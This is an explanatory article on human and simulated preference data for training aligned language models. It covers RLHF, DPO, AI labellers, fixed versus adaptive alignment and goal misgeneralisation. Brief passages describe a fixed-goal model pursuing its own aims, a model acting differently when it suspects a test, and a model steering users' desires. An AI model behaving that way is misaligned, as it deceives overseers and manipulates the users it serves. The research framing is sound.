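# Simulated and human-generated preference data for training aligned AI models

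## What preference data is, and what it means to simulate it

Preference data records which outputs of an AI model someone prefers. Usually a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, but sometimes the person scores a single answer. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on large collections of these judgements. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one when they see both. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is part of alignment, the effort to make AI models do what people want.

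The feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback can also come from a program that applies a rule, or from a second language model that acts as the judge or plays the part of a user. In the *Preference Data* chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Simulated feedback may be less accurate if the stand-ins judge differently from the people they replace. But it may also be useful for experiments, because an experimenter can give simulated people wants that real people rarely have and change those wants at will.

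### From one choice to a trained model

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course that accompanies the book, gives an example of a single preference record. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that "it's basically just physics". The annotator chooses A. The record contains only the prompt, the two responses and that choice. It doesn't include the reason for the choice or a measure of how good A is on its own. Both responses in a pair can be wrong, in which case the choice marks the less wrong one.

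To get from ticks to something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 82% that the annotator picks A. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, since the formula uses only the gap. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

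A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce these scores, typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number. During training it scores both responses in a pair, and the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator ticked A and 1.70 if the annotator ticked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

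The reward model then takes the annotators' place. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They collect comparisons of its outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally they let the language model answer many prompts and use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to push it towards this objective:

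maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β controls the size of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model never saw in training and scores inaccurately, or it could repeat a single high-scoring answer.

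Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to train without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), scores a response by dividing the probability the new model gives it by the probability the starting model gave it, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant, β. DPO then uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, adjusting most for pairs the model currently orders wrongly.

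Such a model can be based on the judgements of a small number of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked outputs. The reward model used about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper says that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers, and not human values in any broader sense.

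The score r depends only on a prompt and a response, so the formula doesn't include who made the choice or when. If half the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, as it would be if every annotator had tossed a coin. In pooled training, one model learns from everyone's preferences together, without information about who gave which. Personalised training adds information about the person, so that the model can respond differently to people who want different things.

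### What people supply

The sky example is a paired comparison, the kind of preference data developers most often train on. Annotators commonly answer on a scale, either five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie, but training usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which response won. The main alternative is a rating, where an annotator gives a single response a mark from 1 to 5. A developer can later turn ratings into pairs by matching a highly rated response with a lower-rated one to the same prompt.

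Products also collect preferences from their users. Some show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. ChatGPT has at times shown two answers side by side and asked which is better, and image generators offer several pictures and record which one the user selects. Conversation logs are a less direct source. WildChat, a public collection, holds 478,498 English conversations between ChatGPT and users from 192 countries. Users typically leave without telling the assistant how it did, so most of the evidence of their preferences in such logs is implicit, such as a rephrased question or an abandoned conversation.

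None of these kinds of human data cleanly measures what someone wants. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asks which is better. The question has no right answer. Lambert adds that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, and can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A single score cannot represent a circular preference. Human data is also expensive, which would be reason enough to look for a substitute. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

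### Four kinds of simulation

"Simulated preferences" covers at least four different things, and they differ in how much the experimenter knows about the preference behind the label.

A scripted teacher is a program that labels comparisons using a reward function known to the experimenter. Scripted teachers are about as old as the modern method of learning from preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. For comparison, it also used a "synthetic oracle" that immediately picked whichever clip had earned more of the task's true reward. No human annotator is that reliable, and Christiano and colleagues assumed when fitting the human labels that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

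*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses scripted teachers with deliberate flaws to choose between pairs of clips. One chooses according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the worse clip. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a third gives more weight to the end of a clip. A fourth declines to judge when both clips are poor, and a fifth declares a tie when the clips are close in quality. The experimenter knows the true preference and every departure from it, and the only human input is the hand-written reward function.

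The experimenter assumes that people judge by something like that function, allowing for the flaws, but they may not. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high disagreement between human and scripted teachers. In one maze task, the human considered which way the robot was heading, while the script only added up rewards and chose the other clip. Scripted teachers also exist for language models. If a prompt demands an answer all in lower case, a few lines of code can check which response complied.

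A general AI labeller is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks one, without imitating any particular person. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the classic example, a method from the AI company Anthropic. Human annotators still compared answers for helpfulness, but a language model compared them for harmlessness, answering each comparison as a multiple-choice question. Training then proceeded as in RLHF. Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* that people write a list of principles, such as whether an answer encourages violence, and the labeller is given some of these along with the two responses, marked A and B. Early versions compared the probabilities the labeller gave to the two letters; newer ones have it write out its reasoning before it chooses. The general term for this kind of labelling is AI feedback.

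Here the experimenter knows the instructions but has no correct labels to check the labeller's answers against. The experimenter assumes that the labeller applies a principle as the people who wrote it would, including in cases those people never considered. The remaining human input is the principles, any labels people still provide, and the human writing on which the labeller was trained.

An AI labeller with a persona is also given a description of the person whose preferences it should imitate, such as a retired nurse who dislikes jargon. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared such judgements with those of the real people and found low and inconsistent agreement. When they let the model add a certainty rating, its high-certainty judgements were better than those of human third parties.

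A few lines about a nurse do not determine which goldfish poem the nurse would like, so the labeller has to guess, even though this method assumes the description is enough. A standard judge prompt printed in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explicitly tells the model to offer one to three speculations about the judge's preferences. *SynthesizeMe!* instead proposes writing the persona from a real user's past interactions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) goes further and gives the labeller a set of comparisons that one named evaluator has already judged. The labeller first decides whether that evaluator would prefer either of two new responses and, if so, which one. The human input can range from nothing, for an invented persona, to a set of the person's own labels, and the experimenter can check the result only if the person is real.

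A user simulator writes the user's side of a conversation. The easiest way to make one is to tell a chatbot to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots do this badly, and that better assistants make worse simulators, because they are too cooperative and poor at judging when to end the conversation. The alternative is to train a model on real users' turns. Naous and colleagues took about 344,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-4o summarise what each user was after, and trained a model to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, or to output a special marker to end the conversation. The choice of simulator greatly affected GPT-4o's score on a set of coding and mathematics tasks. It solved 74.6% of them when a role-playing chatbot posed them and 57.4% when the trained simulator did.

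The experimenter knows the simulated user's goal because the experimenter supplied it. That goal is a summary another model wrote from logs of a real user's conversation, and it is assumed to capture what that user wanted. The logs are the human input that remains. A user simulator also produces only messages, so a person or a model still has to judge how well the assistant did before the conversations can serve as preference data.

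### Three reasons to simulate

The most common reason to simulate preference data is to replace human labels with cheaper ones. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from an AI labeller costs less than a cent. The simulated labels are good enough if people like the model trained on them as much as they would like one trained on human labels. For a pooled model, the labeller may only need to match the typical judgement, which it could do even if it were wrong about everyone with unusual preferences.

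Other researchers simulate preferences to test training methods. With human data nobody can look up the true preference, so when a trained model behaves badly it is hard to tell whether the labels or the training method failed. A scripted teacher makes this easier to tell because its true preferences are known. Lee and colleagues changed one property of the teacher at a time and measured the true reward that the trained agents earned. The two methods they tested did fairly well with correct labels and often poorly with wrong ones. Realism is secondary in such an experiment, because it shows how a method behaves if preferences have a certain form, not whether people's preferences have that form.

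The last reason is to make training data more varied than what real people provide. People's wants may be too similar, or change too little, for a model to learn that it should follow those wants whatever they turn out to be. A perfect simulation of the population wouldn't help, because it would be just as uniform. Experimenters have to add the extra variation deliberately, since simulation doesn't produce it automatically. When Naous and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in opening messages, real users scored 94.01% and GPT-4o playing a user scored 74.42%. This measures variety in wording rather than in wants, but the simulated users were less varied than the real ones.

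People who defend simulated data sometimes use evidence for one of these reasons to support another. For example, evidence that AI labels train a good chatbot does not show that simulated people differ from one another as real people do, and a successful experiment with a scripted teacher is no reason to trust the preferences a model gives when it plays a persona.

### Fixed and adaptive alignment

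The extra variation is needed because the phrase "what people want" is ambiguous. Philosophers call its two readings *de re* (about the thing) and *de dicto* (about what is said). Suppose someone asks for "the plant with the most flowers" on a table. On the *de re* reading, they want a particular plant, perhaps a red geranium, and use the description only to point it out. On the *de dicto* reading, they want whichever plant fits the description. Both readings pick out the geranium as long as it has the most flowers. If somebody then adds a plant with twice as many, the person still wants the geranium on the *de re* reading but wants the new plant on the *de dicto* reading.

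The phrase "aligned with what people want" has the same two readings. Under fixed (or static) alignment, the model pursues what people wanted at training time, even if their wants later change. Under adaptive (or dynamic) alignment, the model pursues whatever the people it serves want now. Suppose people at training time count only physical injury as harm, and later come to count psychological injury too. A model with fixed alignment would still avoid only physical injury, while one with adaptive alignment would start to avoid psychological injury as well.

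A model can behave flexibly without being adaptive. A model whose fixed goal is to follow instructions will do different things for different users. But if people later wanted it to question certain instructions, it would still obey those instructions, because they wanted obedience when they trained it.

Adaptation can also mean two things. A model can adapt to different people, giving brief answers to one user and long ones to another. Or it can adapt to change over time, noticing that a user who liked brief answers in March wants detail in June. A model can do either without the other, for example by learning a correct profile of every user but never revising it, or by tracking shifts in average taste while treating everyone alike. It therefore matters which kind of variation the data contains. A dataset in which ten thousand people each give their opinions once has a lot of variation between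 people but none over time.

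## Why unvarying data cannot separate fixed from adaptive alignment

A model with fixed alignment and a model with adaptive alignment behave the same way as long as people still want what they wanted at training time. Because training rewards behaviour, both models earn the same reward if people's wants never differ or change in the training data, so training cannot favour either. One argument for simulating people's desires starts from this point.

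### The argument for simulated desires

Trainers could make a model adaptive by rewarding it for recognising and doing what someone wants, whatever that is, but the wants in the training data would need to differ. If every user in the data wants polite, accurate and fairly short answers, a model can earn all its reward by giving such answers without finding out what anybody wants. Individual human desires may not vary strongly enough to prevent this, so a model that learns only from natural human data may end up with fixed alignment. Simulated desires that nobody holds work just as well for practice in recognising and fulfilling wants, and simulation lets the trainers decide how much the wants vary, how often each one appears and when it changes.

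Unvarying data favors neither fixed nor adaptive alignment. The conclusion that a model trained on it will probably end up fixed therefore depends on a further assumption, that training leans that way when the data is neutral. There are some reasons to think it does. A constant target is simpler to learn than a moving one. A fixed model also doesn't have to monitor what people want or check its aims against it, and it can get by with less awareness of its situation. But these reasons look fairly weak, because a capable model with fixed goals would do much the same reasoning for a different purpose. It would keep track of what people want because people who share its goals will help it and people who don't may get in its way.

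The claim that people vary too little is a guess too, although researchers can check it by measuring how much real preferences vary.

### One set of desires, two rewards

Varied desires in the training data are necessary to make a model adaptive, but they are not enough, because the result also depends on which desires the model is rewarded for fulfilling. Suppose two training schemes use the same wide range of desires, including one simulated user who wants a training plan for a first marathon and another who wants a richer recipe for chocolate cake. The first scheme rewards the model for fulfilling any desire, so it earns reward for helping both users. The second rewards it only for fulfilling desires of a set kind, such as those that are good for the user's health, so it earns reward for the marathon plan but not for the cake recipe. Both models have to learn to recognise what each user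 wants, but only the first scheme rewards fulfilling those wants whatever they are.

Ordinary pooled training is closer to the set-kind scheme than it may seem. Suppose 70% of simulated users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. A reward model trained on their pooled choices will score short answers higher for everyone. A language model trained against it then gets the most reward by being brief with everyone, including the 30% who prefer long answers. The reward doesn't depend on which user the model is answering, even though the users' preferences differ. Generating a million diverse simulated users doesn't change this if the developer then pools their choices.

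Developers also wouldn't use the any-desire scheme in its pure form, because some users want help hurting people. A trainer who withholds reward for satisfying those desires has already set a fixed limit on the adaptive behaviour, and most people would want that limit to hold even when a user asks to change it.

### Teaching a model what "now" means

Rewarding a model for satisfying any desire could teach it to do whatever anyone might ever want, including things the user no longer wants. Trainers could address this by starting with data in which people want A, then shifting the data so that people want B and no longer want A, and later so that they want C and neither A nor B. The shifts are gradual, like most changes in what real people want. The only constant is that the model earns reward for doing what people want at the time.

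Training on changing preferences can teach a model to adapt only if the model sees the change in its input and has to respond without further training. For example, a user might ask for short answers early in a conversation and later complain that they leave too much out. If the trainers only run stage A, then stage B, then stage C, each stage can overwrite the last. The model would then leave training with the preferences from stage C as a fixed goal, and it would keep that goal after deployment, when its weights no longer change. The trainers would also have to mix the stages, so that no single preference stays correct for long.

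People's immediate preferences can also change while their deeper aims stay the same. Someone who changes jobs may start to prefer detailed answers to short ones, yet have wanted to be well informed all along. A model with the fixed goal of keeping people well informed would handle that change without a mistake. If trainers want a model to adapt when people's deeper aims change, they need data in which those aims change.

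The same overlap makes testing difficult. A newly deployed adaptive model behaves exactly like a fixed one until people's wants change, so a test requires a change that the model believes is real. A model that suspects a test may act as its testers hope. Trainers also have good reason to want models that detect false reports of what people now want, since anyone could misuse an adaptive model that accepts every report, but this ability makes a model harder to test with a false report. Testers could wait for a real change in human wants, but that may take years. Reading a model's goals directly from its weights would avoid the problem if anyone could do it reliably. Experimenters can partly avoid it by planting a change of preference in simulated users, since the model then sees the same kind of messages that a user with a real change of mind would send.

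### What 300 comparisons can settle

Natural data surely contains some variation in what users want, and an example can show how much a small amount helps separate fixed from adaptive alignment. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 comparisons, and each record includes enough about the user to show what that user wants. In 9,700 of them, the user wants what most people want. In the other 300, the user and the majority would prefer different responses. Annotators mark the wrong response one time in ten.

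Two hypotheses compete to explain the ticks. On the fixed hypothesis they follow the majority's wish, and on the adaptive hypothesis they follow the wish of the particular user. In the 9,700 ordinary comparisons both hypotheses give the same probabilities, so those comparisons are no help at all. In each of the other 300, one hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the tick and the other gives 0.1. If the adaptive hypothesis is true, nine ticks in ten favour it by a factor of nine, and one in ten counts against it by the same factor. On average, each such comparison supplies

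0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

of evidence for the truth. A nat is a unit of evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The 300 comparisons together supply about 527 nats, which puts the odds at roughly 10^229 to one. That is absurdly more than anyone needs. Ten such comparisons would typically give odds of tens of millions to one. But with no such comparisons the evidence is exactly zero, and it would still be zero if the dataset had ten billion records.

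A statistician comparing the two hypotheses would therefore decide between them almost at once. But training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons, and 527 nats spread over 10,000 comparisons is only about 0.05 each. A model that always sides with the majority matches 87.6% of the labels, and a model that follows the user matches 90%. A developer who saw 87.6% could easily blame the shortfall on careless annotators. If the records left out who the user was, the model couldn't do better than 87.6%, because the 300 unusual wishes would look like extra noise, raising the apparent noise rate from 10% to 12.4%.

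The calculation also makes the data look more informative than they are, because it compares only two hypotheses. Suppose all 300 disagreements are about the length of answers. Then a third hypothesis, that the labels match the user's preference on length and the majority's on everything else, fits exactly as well as the adaptive one. The 527 nats are evidence against the purely fixed hypothesis but don't help distinguish the other two. Distinguishing them would require examples in which users disagree with the majority about something besides length.

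### Rewards that no data can tell apart

Researchers who study reward learning call this problem partial identifiability. Several reward functions fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the set of these functions the feasible set.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when the ambiguity matters. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of that data can separate R1 from R2. They treat the intended use as another function, g, which might return the best behaviour under a given reward. The ambiguity does no harm if

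f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

so that every candidate leads to the same result in use. Fixed and adaptive goals meet this condition while people's wants stay put. They fail it as soon as g means behaviour among people whose wants have changed.

Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited pairwise comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can happen in the training environment, but do not constrain it for steps that can't. They assume that the judge making the comparisons errs in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. These errors help because their rate reveals how much better one option is, which a perfect judge's choices would not. By analogy, if no user in the data ever wants a certain thing, the data does not determine what the model should do for a user who does.

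Expert demonstrations can leave the reward even more ambiguous. For any action whose consequences in the new environment differ from those in training, and any value one chooses, some reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that value. The proof requires that the reward may depend on the state an action leads to. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity, and sampling several populations with different wants might do the same for preference data.

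The choice of what judges compare also matters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that comparisons can fail to identify the reward even when every label is correct. For example, suppose a task ends when the agent reaches an exit. Under one reward function the agent loses a point for each step, and under another it gains a point. Two clips of equal length differ by the same amount under both, so judges make the same choices whichever function they follow. But the agent should hurry to the exit under the first function and never leave under the second.

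### The coin at the end of the level

These theorems establish what the data leaves open, but they don't predict which candidate a trained model will adopt. The best-known experiment on that question used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

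A program generated the training levels with varied layouts and hazards, and the designers had built the game to reward general skill. But this variety did not separate "get the coin" from "go right". Preference data can have the same fault. Ten thousand prompts on ten thousand subjects do not help separate fixed from adaptive alignment if the users all want the same thing from the answers.

Another of their experiments shows how an agent behaves when its training data fit more than one goal. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Either choice was consistent with its training, but the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the agent's inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others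 when the data support both.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. With just 2% of levels changed, agents went for the displaced coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. This seems encouraging for natural data, since unusual wishes made up 3% of the example of 10,000 comparisons. Varying the coin's position within a limited range can also be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese within a region in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer led reliably to the cheese.

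In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later tested much smaller shares and found that rare exceptions often aren't enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward by pursuing the wrong goal there. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. A dataset with 3% unusual wishes would fall between these thresholds, so we can't firmly predict its effect from the maze results. The maze agents also learned from scratch and from a reliable reward, whereas language models trained on human labels do neither.

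Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that training can fail to remove a wrong goal when only a small share of levels, α, distinguishes it from the right one. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. The wrong goal can therefore survive if training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score and α is no larger than ε. The theorem doesn't show that the wrong goal will survive, but it explains how training can miss a difference that a statistician would find obvious.

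Their remedy is a second program that finds levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, and has the agent practise on them more often. Rare distinguishing levels then come up repeatedly. The strongest version, which computed the best possible score exactly, gave robust results at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. A comparable method for preference data would train more heavily on the users a model serves worst, but it could only amplify variation already in the data. In the experiments, when no training level was distinguishing, the regret-based method worked only if the program's edits could create some. This is about as close as the experiments come to supporting simulated desires, since it suggests that better training may be enough when variation is rare but that someone has to create variation when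 there is none.

The method also needs reliable rewards in the unusual cases, and these are harder to get for people's preferences than for a task like finding cheese. A simulated user's wishes are known because they were made up, but when a real user seems to want something odd, the label may be wrong.

Labels may not be needed everywhere, however. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward information there. The paper reports that this agent learned the right goal. A standard agent got the coin in 59% of such levels, though an agent that only runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Seeing the coin away from the end of the level may be useful even when nobody tells the agent which one is the goal.

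### What a language model brings with it

A CoinRun agent starts training with no concept of coins, whereas a language model starts preference training after reading a vast amount of text by people who wanted different things and argued about them. It can already represent both a user who hates small talk and a user who loves it. So "do what this person wants" may be a simple idea for it, and a few hundred informative examples or fewer may be enough for the model to adopt that idea as its rule. This is probably the best reason to doubt that natural data leads to fixed alignment.

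Pretraining doesn't settle the question, because a model can know what people want without aiming to provide it. The fixed model in the argument above has this knowledge and uses it for its own goals. Pretraining also makes other rules easy to learn. One is "do what a typical user would approve of", which fits nearly all natural data. Another is a list of types of people, with the right behaviour for each.

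A fixed list of preferences is a particular problem for simulated data. Suppose a developer invents 500 personas, gives each its own preferences and trains a model until it serves all 500 well. The model may have learned to work out what a person wants, or it may have memorised the 500 sets of preferences and learned to recognise which persona it is dealing with. It would behave the same way towards the 500 personas in both cases, so the developer could not tell which it had learned by testing it on them, however often.

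The two models behave differently with a user who isn't in the table. Suppose the table holds one user who likes 50-word answers and one who likes 400-word answers, and a new user wants 150 words. A model that infers what a user wants would settle near 150 after a few reactions, while a model that relies on the table would pick the closest match, 50. More reactions from the user would only make it more confident in that wrong match.

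*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of behaviour in small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Each task was a hidden rule that turned eight input numbers into one output number, with some noise. The transformer was given up to 16 examples made with one rule and had to predict each output from the examples before it. Training used only a limited set of rules, and the experimenters varied its size.

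They could calculate exactly how a table would behave. It takes a weighted average of the stored rules, with most weight on those that best explain the examples so far. With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers closely matched the table, doing very well on familiar rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, they began to beat the table on new ones, and eventually they came close to the best possible general method for a rule of any kind. More examples of the same rules pushed the transformer towards the table below a threshold that lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and towards the general method above it.

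In this setting, a transformer that minimised its training loss completely would become the table. The transformers that could handle new rules did slightly worse on the old ones than they might have. The general method survived here because training was imperfect, whereas in the maze experiments imperfect training left the wrong goal in place. So it isn't safe to assume that longer training on a fixed set of personas will make a model more adaptive. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models that started with a general method but reverted to memorised tasks when training went on long enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that this never happens above some critical level of diversity.

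We can't tell from this how many personas are enough. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), which studies a simplified transformer, puts the change at about the point where the number of training tasks passes the number of dimensions in which they can differ. With eight dimensions, that would be about eight tasks, which is thousands of times fewer than the threshold Raventós and colleagues found with full transformers. They also found that more variety is needed when tasks have more dimensions, and when models have more layers or wider internal representations. If something similar holds for people's wants, which surely differ in more than eight ways, larger models may need more varied users before they stop relying on a table. But these transformers began with random weights, and a pretrained language model may already have a general method to build on.

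A developer who trains on simulated people therefore has to keep some desires out of training entirely and test the model on those. New personas that combine tastes from training are a weak test, because a slightly larger lookup table, with a row for each taste, would pass it.

### Whether to follow what people want now

Adaptive alignment, the aim assumed so far, usually seems better than holding people to what they wanted years ago. But sometimes the most likely reason for wanting a model to change its goal is a bad one, and in those cases a fixed goal is a safeguard.

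"What people want now" is also ambiguous, because a person's preferences can conflict at a single moment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers of momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A user might ask an assistant on Sunday for help to stop shopping online, then ask it on Friday night to find the cheapest pair of boots. A model trained to fulfil the most recent desire would find the boots, while one trained to serve the longer-term commitment would remind the user of Sunday's request. Both follow the user's current wants in some sense, and a record that contains only Friday's request cannot show which the user would endorse.

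Kanwal and Tran also argue that people partly form their preferences through the tools they use, including AI. They cite evidence that choosing an option can make people value it more, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. An assistant that suggests an option may therefore help create the preference that the next round of data records. If the model earns reward for fulfilling any desire, it also has an incentive to steer people towards desires that are easy to fulfil, whereas a fixed model has an incentive to keep people wanting what they wanted at training time. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern both how well AI systems satisfy people's preferences and how the systems influence those preferences over time.

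Simulated users can hide a model's tendency to steer what people want. If a script changes the simulated users' preferences from A to B to C on a schedule, the model cannot influence them. It could pass every test with these users and still learn to steer real ones. To detect this in simulation, the experimenter has to build users whose preferences respond to what the model tells them.

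## How much real people's preferences vary

The argument for simulated desires assumes that real people's wants vary too little to teach a model to follow them. Preference data can vary because people differ from one another, though the options they see can reveal or hide those differences. One person may also judge the same answer differently on two days, and what a person wants can change over months or years. Researchers have measured the differences between people in some detail but have hardly measured change over time.

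### Differences between people

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. The researchers collected 60 prompts of the kind people send chatbots every day, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt they prepared three responses, one at each end of a scale of values and a balanced one in between. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, picked a favourite from the three prepared responses and an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3.

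Most of the prompts (70%) concerned two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and custom, to secular-rational values, such as reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. For example, if someone writes about coping with a loss, a traditional response might offer religious comfort, while a secular-rational one might say that healing takes time.

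Each choice scored 0 for the response at the traditional or survival end of a scale, 0.5 for the balanced response and 1 for the response at the other end. A participant's position on each scale was the average of these scores. In all five countries, positions clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four corners. Some of this spread is chance, because each participant saw only about 14 prompts across the two scales, or about seven per scale if they were evenly divided. With seven choices, someone picking at random among the three prepared responses would land at least 0.2 from the middle of a scale about a quarter of the time.

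Much of the research on individual preferences uses PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants first described themselves and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. Each rating includes an ID for the person who gave it, so researchers can train or test a model on one person's preferences.

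PRISM participants largely agreed that an AI model should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they disagreed about whether it should reflect their own values. The first three qualities received average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Reflecting their values averaged 54, with answers spread across most of the scale. The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Even the most popular model among US participants would win only 45% of the time against three others picked at random.

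That 45% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because a model's answers vary in quality from prompt to prompt, so the best model would often lose even if everyone had the same taste. PRISM probably also overstates how much people disagree about everyday requests, since Kirk and colleagues asked for a topic involving values or controversy in two out of three conversations. The survey by Zhang and colleagues used ordinary requests and still found wide differences, but unlike most preference data, it offered people responses written to differ.

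### What the options hide

Zhang and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two scales. In English, every model leaned towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Of the people surveyed, 59% scored lower than every model on at least one scale, so Zhang and colleagues counted only the other 41% as matched by the models. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

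This affects preference data because language models usually write the options that people choose between. Developers typically draw several responses independently, using a setting called temperature to control how random the word choice is. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four responses drawn this way contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. On average across models, traditional answers appeared in only 15% of sets and survival-oriented answers in 30%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since more random wording does not mean more varied values.

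A religious person who sees four secular responses can only pick the best secular one, so their recorded choices may look just like a secular person's even though the two want different things. The CoinRun experiments had a similar problem, because the coin was at the end of every training level and an agent that had learned to reach the coin behaved the same as one that had learned to reach the end.

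As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. A simple way to do this is to ask one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. That instruction doesn't name traditional or survival-oriented values, but with it, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

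Zhang and colleagues then tested what a model could learn from each kind of response set. Using prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o label comparisons by always choosing the response closer to a given value, such as tradition, so that the labels reflected a clear and consistent preference. They trained two Llama models on these labels with several methods and measured how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's on the chosen value. The trained models won only about half the time when the responses were sampled independently, even with PRISM's original responses from 21 different models. They won around 70 to 90% of the time when the responses came from negatively correlated sampling with a single model.

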